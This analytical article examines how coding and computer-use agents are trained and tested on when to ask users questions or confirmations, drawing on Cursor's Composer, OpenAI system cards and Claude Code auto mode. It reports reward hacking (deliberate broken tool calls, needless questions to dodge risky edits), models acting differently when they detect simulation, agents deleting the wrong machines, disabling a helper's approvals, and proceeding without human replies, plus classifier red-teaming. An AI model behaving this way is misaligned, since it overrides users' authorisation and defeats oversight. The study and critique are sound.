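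In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82–84% when leading commercial models played the user. Those models are trained to be helpful assistants, so when they play customers they are clearer and more cooperative than customers usually are. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, makes a similar point when it orders training methods from those with cooperative simulated users to those with vague and emotional ones, with UserRL near the cooperative end.

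Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations to reproduce 13 awkward habits, including changing the requirements partway through and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Across nine other simulated users, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The `ask_human` tool has none of these habits, and it answers most well-aimed questions immediately, without showing impatience. An agent trained with it could learn to expect more helpful answers than people will give. Real users' reactions can also distort how an agent asks questions. Cursor's agent learned from them to ask too many.

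## Cursor's Composer, trained on the reactions of real users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on what real customers do with the model's work, whereas the experiments in the previous sections trained agents with a simulated user or no user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

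The researchers use this method because the person is much harder to simulate than the computer. A developer can copy a code repository and a terminal almost exactly, but the deployed agent also works with someone who oversees and redirects it. A model that simulates this person introduces its own errors, such as the excessive cooperation that Phan and colleagues found in simulated customers.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. The account of Composer's training describes how the company worked in early 2026, which may have changed since.

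### From a user's reaction to a new version

Each cycle starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Software in the editor records how they respond to it, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version for regressions, including on CursorBench, its benchmark of real coding sessions. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle begins again.

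The speed helps because the method works best when the model being trained also produced the data. With older data, Jackson and colleagues see a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Live training can't replace simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for the training, explains that a model can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times. A real request produces only one attempt, which is too few for GRPO's comparisons, and a bad attempt spoils the user's work. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, adds that people won't use a poor model, so it has to be good before it can collect any feedback. Any effect simulated training has on an agent's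 habit of asking is therefore already present when live training begins.

### What the test results leave open

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. After real-time training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error for these figures, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. If the percentages are relative changes and, for example, 80% of edits stayed before the training, about 82% stayed afterwards.

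*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor measures similar outcomes when it tests changes to its harness. Its "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

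An agent could improve on all three measures by avoiding difficult work. Suppose it receives 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky, and makes an edit for each. If users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, they keep 80 of the 100. If the agent instead answers every risky request with a question, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 90%, even though users get eight fewer edits they wanted. The other two measures could also improve, because few people would complain about a plausible question and a question takes less time to write than an edit.

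These numbers are invented, and Cursor's gains may well be real. But a rise in the share of edits that users keep means little unless we also know what share of requests led to an edit. The A/B results don't include that figure, which fell sharply at one point in Composer's training.

### How questions became a way to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer intended. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Composer learned to make such calls on purpose. Cursor then began counting broken calls as negative examples.

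In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid rushing into edits, but a quirk of the reward meant that "the incentive never reverses", and without intervention editing rates "decrease precipitously". The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which it says stabilised the behaviour.

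Cursor hasn't published the reward. When the podcast's host asked about it, Cassano declined to answer, and he described the live signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad". The following example is therefore constructed. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns 0. If the user will keep the edit with probability *p*, the expected reward for editing is

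*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the agent does better by asking, however clear the request.

| Request | Chance the user keeps the edit | Reward for editing | Reward for asking | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | Edit |
| Clear but hard to carry out | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | Ask |
| Unclear, with one likely meaning | 60% | +0.2 | 0 | Edit |
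| Unclear, with several likely meanings | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | Ask |

In the second row, the question is useless because the user has already said exactly what they want and the agent's difficulty is with the code. In the third row, the agent skips a question that might have prevented a rejection in four cases out of ten. The reward depends on the agent's chance of success, which is affected by both how clear the request is and how hard the work is.

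This incentive is the reverse of that in the earlier date example, where a wrong guess was penalized no more than a question. The agent would still edit whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Cursor's description suggests a stronger incentive to ask, possibly because credit carries over from later turns. Suppose an agent with an 80% chance of success can raise it to 85% by asking a question without penalty. Editing at once has an expected reward of 0.6, and asking first has an expected reward of 0.7. The agent then gains by asking before almost every edit, even when the answer helps only slightly.

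### When doing nothing should be free

Cursor had used a reward of this form before, for a product it suited. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training of Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change while they type. In the published illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward is positive only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so the model learns to show nothing below that threshold. The actual reward also accounted for the size of the suggestion.

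The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If those are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

A score of zero for showing no suggestion is reasonable for Tab because the programmer keeps typing. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a needless question has lost time and still has the bug, so zero is too high a score for that question.

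Academic experiments show how heavily an agent can overuse an action that carries no penalty. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that answers chemistry questions with software tools. When the researchers rewarded it for making the necessary calls without penalising extra ones, it made 18.33 calls per question, although 3.15 were enough. About half were repeats, and in 97% of episodes it used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding a term for precision, which is also what penalises useless questions in Ask-F1, brought the average down to about 3.1. The same thing could happen with questions to a person, who, unlike software, can lose patience.

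Other researchers have anticipated this problem with the questions agents ask. *InfoPO* (2026) warns that rewarding information gain could encourage broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because long replies change the agent's next steps even when they contain nothing the task needs. *Doctor-R1* (2025) raises a similar concern about medical agents that ask repetitive, safe questions. Early in training, its researchers instead observed repetitive sympathy, which raised the agent's empathy score but told it little about the patient.

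### Putting a price on a question

An obvious fix is to penalize questions. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 per question in the constructed example, and the agent also receives credit for the edit that follows. On a clear but hard request with a 40% chance of success, editing scores −0.2 on average, while asking a useless question first scores −0.5. On an unclear request with the same chance, where the answer would raise it to 90%, asking first scores +0.5, so the agent now has a reason to distinguish unclear requests from hard ones.

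The penalty for asking doesn't fully close the loophole. An agent that asks and then never edits loses only 0.3, which is still better than editing when the chance of success is below 35%. A larger penalty would narrow the loophole further but would also discourage useful questions. Cursor hasn't disclosed whether it penalized questions, rewarded editing or did something else.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a later technique that could target particular questions the model asks. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point in an attempt where the model made a mistake, then trains the model to act, without the hint, more as it would have with it. The training applies only to that turn. Cursor used this for tool errors, coding style and communication. For a needless question, the hint could be that the user has already specified the format, but somebody would still have to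 decide which questions were needless.

Composer's simulated training contains pressures in the other direction. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an effort penalty that counts turns, tool calls and the amount of text, and rises most steeply at the start of a task. If a question adds a turn, it is penalized most on easy requests, where it is usually least useful. Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified a tiny deduction for confirming in the earlier refund example. Without that division, the advantages there would be −0.005 and +0.005 instead of −1 and +1. Developers can therefore weaken an accidental penalty on confirming without adding a user to the episode.

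The company also tests whether Composer leaves the code unchanged when a user only wants a question answered. An agent that had almost stopped editing could do well on this test, so catching the failure described above also requires testing whether the agent starts work immediately on clear requests.

### What users' complaints can catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes "a bug report". They add that this requires a reward that captures what users want, which the reward failed to do when the agent asked questions to avoid risky edits. They also don't credit user complaints with exposing that problem. A user can't easily tell that one sensible-looking question is a way to avoid an edit, but a fall in editing across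 thousands of sessions is easy to see.

Asking for confirmation is even harder to learn from users' reactions. Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it deleted a file without permission and the user noticed a day later, the deletion might never lower the reward. Rare accidents would also contribute little to an average over billions of tokens. Cursor doesn't report how live training affected requests for permission, so we can't tell from Composer's excessive clarifying questions whether it would wait for a "yes" before acting.

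### Models that recognise a simulation

Cassano gives another reason to train on real use. He says a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. When it recognises a simulation, he says, it tries tricks that have earned reward there before. He gives no example of this, doesn't say how often it happens, and describes no test for it.

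If Cassano is right, habits may transfer poorly from simulation to deployment. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model might stop asking questions only in settings where nobody can answer. But a model that learns to ask a simulated user might also fail to ask a real one, in which case its results on a simulated benchmark would overstate how often it consults people. He was talking about tricks that raise the reward, so his remark makes both possibilities more plausible but doesn't show that either has happened.

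Cursor's main response is to make the simulation more realistic. It runs training episodes on virtual machines that can host a full development environment, and supplies the tools from a separate copy of its production systems. Cursor deliberately keeps some differences, including stricter checks on tool calls and the removal of certain tools. Even with better machines, it is still apparent that no person is replying.

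Cursor was well placed to measure the problem because it could run the same version of Composer in simulation and with real users. Its researchers could have matched simulated requests to real ones and compared how often the model asked about each. A large gap would mean that simulated tests are a poor guide to how often Composer asks in the product.

Live training avoids the artificial setting, but its rewards will have to change as agents work alone for longer. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit, which they think will make feedback rarer but clearer. If an agent asks a question five minutes after the user leaves, the work could then stall for the whole afternoon, but a wrong guess could waste the same afternoon. A reward that penalizes questions by the right amount in short sessions could therefore be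 badly wrong for long ones.

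## OpenAI's change from one confirmation policy to configurable ones

When Cursor corrected its reward, it trained a single tendency to ask the user into the model's weights, and that tendency applied to every user. OpenAI trained confirmation in much the same way until March 2026. It now trains its models to read a confirmation policy, written instructions listing which actions need approval, and to ask when the policy requires it.

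### One built-in rule

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and its successor, ChatGPT agent, that July. Both could use websites for a user by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, which OpenAI calls computer use. OpenAI trained them to ask the user to confirm consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, before taking them. It has since changed how it tests this behaviour, so the confirmation rates it published for those two products can't be compared with the later rates below.

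Confirmation depends on the model more in computer use than in coding. A harness can detect a shell command that deletes files and hold it for approval. But a click on "Place order" looks to the harness much like a click on "Next page", so the model has to recognise that the click will spend the user's money.

A rule built into the weights is hard to adjust because OpenAI would have to retrain the model to change it. A shop that uses an agent to test its checkout page with fake orders would get the same interruptions as a customer with a real credit card.

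### Rules supplied as text

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the new method, in which OpenAI trained the model to follow two policies given to it as text. One is OpenAI's platform policy, which covers high-risk actions. The other comes from the developer who builds a product on the model. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions, puts the platform above the developer. A developer should therefore be able to require approval for every calendar change, or for none, but not to waive a confirmation that the platform requires.

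OpenAI says it made the change so that it could correct the platform policy quickly if a problem appeared, and so that developers could adapt their own policies to their products. Users might eventually be able to make the policy stricter for themselves, although OpenAI didn't offer this when it launched GPT-5.4.

OpenAI therefore trains its model to follow stated rules about when to ask for confirmation. The model presumably saw more than one policy in training, because with a single fixed policy it could have learned the behaviour while ignoring the text. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how many policies it used, how it wrote or sampled them, or whether a simulated user answered the model's requests for confirmation. It also doesn't say whether it tested the model on policies unlike those in training, which would help show whether the model follows the rules it reads or only recognises a few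 familiar templates.

A good way to test whether a model follows its confirmation policy would be to give it the same task under two different policies. Suppose the agent is about to buy a $40 train ticket, and one policy requires approval above $20 while the other requires it above $100. A model that follows the policy would ask under the first and buy without asking under the second. A model that is cautious regardless of the policy would ask both times, and a hasty one would buy both times without asking. None of the results below comes from such a comparison.

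### Confirmation scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced an improved confirmation test with GPT-5.4 and also ran it on earlier models. It reported further results from the test in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers three models named Sol, Terra and Luna.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
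|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.2 came before the change and GPT-5.4 after it, and their scores are identical. The test shows neither harm nor improvement from the new training, whose purpose was flexibility, which the test doesn't appear to measure. The three cards also omit how OpenAI calculates the scores and how many cases they cover. If every case calls for a confirmation, a model that asked before every click would get a perfect score.

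### The same models with and without a policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a more informative comparison. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, such as email, project management and sales applications, both with and without a confirmation policy in the model's instructions. It designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate of bad outcomes without the policy and the second is the rate with it.

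| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 19.7% / 7.2% | 13.5% / 5.7% | 18.8% / 8.0% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 33.5% / 5.3% | 24.6% / 4.6% | 38.0% / 7.4% | 6.8% / 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 15.6% / 7.3% | 10.6% / 6.6% | 12.9% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |
| Data leak | 15.4% / 8.5% | 9.6% / 4.6% | 14.1% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.5% |

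The policy cut the overall rate by 57–63% in the three GPT-5.6 models. Each model's weights were the same with and without the policy, so this is good evidence that the text changes what the models do. It is weaker evidence that they follow the details, because the comparison was with no policy, and a general warning to be careful might have had some of the same effect. The table also omits possible downsides, such as needless confirmations and unfinished tasks.

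The results also show that a model's caution can depend heavily on its prompt. Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in the earlier test, but its rate of unauthorised transactions here was 38.0% without the policy. A product that left the policy out would have a much less careful agent, though OpenAI limits this risk by supplying one by default. OpenAI hasn't published this comparison for a model with a built-in rule, so it's unknown whether the new training made models less careful when no policy is present.

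Astra did almost as well without the policy as with it. OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a supplied policy, so a developer can apparently combine configurable rules with a cautious default. But Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

### Undoing the agent's work and keeping the user's

OpenAI added simulated user work to some of its coding training, so the repository was no longer just a throwaway copy. OpenAI trained agents to undo their own changes after a long stretch of work without touching changes that appeared to come from a user.

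Suppose an agent edits four files and the user rewrites a function in a fifth. The user then asks the agent to undo everything it did. Resetting the repository to its last saved version would remove the agent's edits but also erase the user's rewrite, so the agent has to keep track of which changes are its own.

Such an episode can teach some respect for the user even if nobody is available to answer questions, because a careless command now has something to destroy. OpenAI reports results on difficult cases with long histories:

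| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.4 improved mainly at preserving the user's work, and GPT-5.5 improved mainly at undoing its own work. If the scores are shares of attempts, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in more than 40% of them. The models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI also doesn't say how closely the test cases resemble the training cases.

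A separate test measures whether agents overwrite a user's changes during an ordinary task. Earlier models had extra cautionary instructions both in this test and in deployment. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting changes when they don't have those instructions, while also improving their autonomy. Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites (0.83 against 0.88), but both scored 0.44 on completing the task without overwriting anything.

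After moving the rules on confirmation from the model's weights into the prompt, OpenAI thus moved caution about overwriting from the prompt into the weights. Training in this caution suits almost everyone, because hardly any user wants to lose their own work. People differ widely in which purchases and messages they want to approve, so it makes sense to keep those rules in the prompt, where they can be changed.

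### When the user's edit conflicts with the task

Protecting everything the user has written isn't always right, because the user can make a mistake. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents whose users change the code while the agents are working. In a collection of real coding sessions, the researchers found that 59% included repository changes attributed to the user.

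The main experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first had three models attempt each task, to find out which lines of code mattered for the fix. A separate coding agent then wrote a small, plausible edit to those lines that conflicted with the task, on average seven changed lines long. Each such edit had to pass three checks:

- The tests fail with the user's edit alone.
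- The tests pass with the correct fix alone.
- The tests fail with both.

When the agent being tested read or changed the affected lines, the software applied the edit and sent a message from a simulated user mentioning the edit. This could happen up to three times per task.

The edits lowered the success rate of all nine models, by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 fell only from 80.5% to 79.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.2% to 83.3%. MiniMax M2.7, which ranked third when working alone, dropped from 76.5% to 62.7% and ranked eighth. Qwen3-Coder-480B lost the most, 16.5 points. Success when working alone was therefore a poor predictor of how well most of these models would work with an active user.

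Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models small edits that were consistent with the task, their average success changed by just 0.1 points, compared with a loss of 7.2 points from the conflicting edits. Announcing an edit didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the edit appeared silently and 12.0 when the user also mentioned it, though the difference could be noise.

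The researchers examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 left it in place in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with code that was also wrong.

The two tests reward almost opposite behaviour. An agent that never touched the user's changes would do well at preserving user work in OpenAI's test and fail SWE-Touch. In a smaller sample that the researchers studied closely, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit in 90% of runs. This was how to pass the tests, but the user had just made that edit and said so, and might have changed their mind about the task.

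In a real session, an agent would often do best to point out the conflict and ask which version the user wants. SWE-Touch scores only the final code, and its simulated user speaks when the agent reaches the edited lines, not when the agent has a question. Its scores therefore can't distinguish an agent that would have consulted the user from one that overrules them. Tan and colleagues suggest that future training should reward agents for asking for clarification where necessary, as well as for combining compatible changes and resolving conflicts.

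The edits were also wrong by design, whereas many real edits help the agent, so the 7.7 points don't estimate how much agents' success rates fall in everyday use. The results on longer tasks are even less certain. On 25 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10, but with two attempts per task, these are differences of four and five runs.

### Confirmations that nobody needs

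OpenAI also treats unnecessary requests for permission as a fault, and includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its checks for deceptive behaviour after finding the problem in GPT-5.1 Thinking. To check GPT-5.4 before release, it took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically.

The GPT-5.6 card helps explain why asking the user a question can be called "deceptive." OpenAI defines the fault as a way of avoiding the task, in which the agent asks for permission when it could already act and neither a policy nor an ambiguity requires it to wait. Composer had a similar habit of asking questions to put off risky edits.

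This definition depends on the policy in force. Asking before a routine reply is correct if the rules require approval for every email, but a fault if they require it only for emails to strangers. Training that penalised asking under every policy would teach the model to ignore the difference between policies.

The published evidence on needless confirmations is more limited than the evidence on missing ones. In the GPT-5.6 card, the tasks built around this definition measure how well a second model can detect needless confirmations from the agent's reasoning, not how often the agent asks for them.

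### Too few questions, then more

Over the same period, some OpenAI models began to ask for less information. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 "seeks much less context than GPT-5.2". GPT-5.4 gave more precise answers when it had enough information and was better at asking for details before referring someone to care, but it was worse at asking when information might be missing. The overall score on the criteria used for this comparison doesn't show that decline, because it rose from 94.5% to 96.6%.

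The card does not explain why the model asked fewer useful questions than its predecessor. The conversations were about health, not agent tasks, and nothing connects the change to the new confirmation training or to episodes without a user. The results show only that such a drop can occur while confirmation scores stay the same.

A month later, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 as a model that "asks for less guidance". OpenAI's tests on internal coding work also found more cases where the model acted when the user had only asked a question, or treated existing work as its own, though nearly all were minor. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and deleted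 working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

Sol scored 0.93 for general confirmation, close to GPT-5.5's 0.94. One test covers computer use and the other coding, so the results don't contradict each other. But a high score for confirming purchases and messages is little reassurance about an agent that manages servers.

Astra, by contrast, is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, according to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers. This can lead it to stop when the user expected it to continue, so the guide offers sample instructions to reduce what it calls unnecessary approval pauses. One tells the model to finish all the work it is already authorised to do, so that the user's approval is the last step before, for example, publishing a website. The same instruction says that the model needs no permission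 for reversible tasks or for anything the request strongly implies.

These instructions are confirmation policies in everyday use, and asking late lets the user inspect a finished result instead of approving a vague plan. However, the model has to judge what a request "strongly implies". OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding partly to models reading their instructions too permissively, and found that Sol's problems could be worse when the prompt stressed persistence. Astra may handle such prompts better, but the guide includes no measurements.

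Astra overstepped less often than Sol on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI reconstructed from its employees' coding sessions. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted a helper agent that would run every hour, repair failing tests and merge the changes once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper broader permissions than it needed and switched off approval for individual actions. An agent that sets up other agents may therefore choose their approval settings.

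### Asking without waiting for an answer

The UK's AI Security Institute tested what Astra does when it asks for permission and no person replies. The institute gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions (81%). It sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages, even in cases where its reasoning identified them as automated. The summary doesn't specify whether the two percentages cover the same runs.

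As in the retail experiment, counting requests for permission would not reveal this problem. Astra also often suspected, sometimes with good reason, that the environment was simulated, and the institute is still investigating whether that made it more likely to proceed.

A stated rule again made a large difference. Astra carried out attacks outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

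## Claude Code and the decline of approval by hand

A developer who wants training to resemble deployment has to choose which approval setting to copy. The most detailed public data on how people use these settings comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code, where the obvious setting to copy changed during 2026. At the start of the year, users in a new session had to approve nearly every edit and command. By the end of the year, a second model did most of that checking.

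### From a prompt for every command to auto mode

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents' safety features, records the older default, now called Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode and its classifier on 24 March as a research preview for customers on one business plan. All users had access to auto mode by 10 July.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Large companies and customers who pay through the API still had to opt in.

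On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default on the same three plans within a week. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those on older models, those in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health data, and those where an administrator has turned auto mode off. Automated scripts also start in Manual mode, although no one is present to see a prompt.

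### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic's main argument for the change is approval fatigue, users' tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 2% of prompts were for bad commands, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 98%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

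Many users take steps to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost anything. About 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed altogether.

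Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, since a plan is short, comes before the work and concerns choices that the user cares about. But the rejection rates for plans and commands measure different things. Users decline a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change. Someone who wants only one step changed may well choose it, so many of these rejections are probably requests for revision.

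Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the fatigue argument. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. But almost half of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect they understate the share who have become less careful.

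Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A developer who trained a model on approval logs as examples of what users want would therefore be treating thousands of hurried clicks as considered decisions.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

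The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which makes it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they caught six, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

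Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But the low initial rate suggests that fatigue explains only part of the problem.

The testers probably caught fewer harmful commands than they would have on their own projects. A mistaken approval couldn't damage anything they owned, and they were less likely to know what a normal command looked like in an unfamiliar project. Being evaluated may have made them more careful, but nothing hinted that the study was about safety, so they may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. The 13.6% is therefore a weak estimate of how often programmers would catch a command that threatened their own work. But a more realistic setting would have to change the result enormously to reverse the 75-point gap.

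The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. To interpret the result, readers also need to know how often auto mode blocks harmless work. The engineering post gives that rate from a different test, described below.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It designed the study, chose what to publish and sells models that are more useful when they can work unattended for hours. It says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, though customers who adopt a new mode may differ from those who don't. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

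### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

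This comparison is less informative than it looks, because users choose their own mode and may keep Manual mode for their riskiest work. It also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions but three in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall.

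Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permissions bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions looked like an ordinary step in running the tests.

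### What the classifier misses

In auto mode, according to the engineering post, reading files and editing code inside the project need no review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, a slower second stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

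Adding the second stage also lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than its user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, but the complete system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the complete system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which could make the result look better than it would on new cases.

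Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people reviewing actions in their own projects do catch real mistakes, although the collection can't show how many they miss. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

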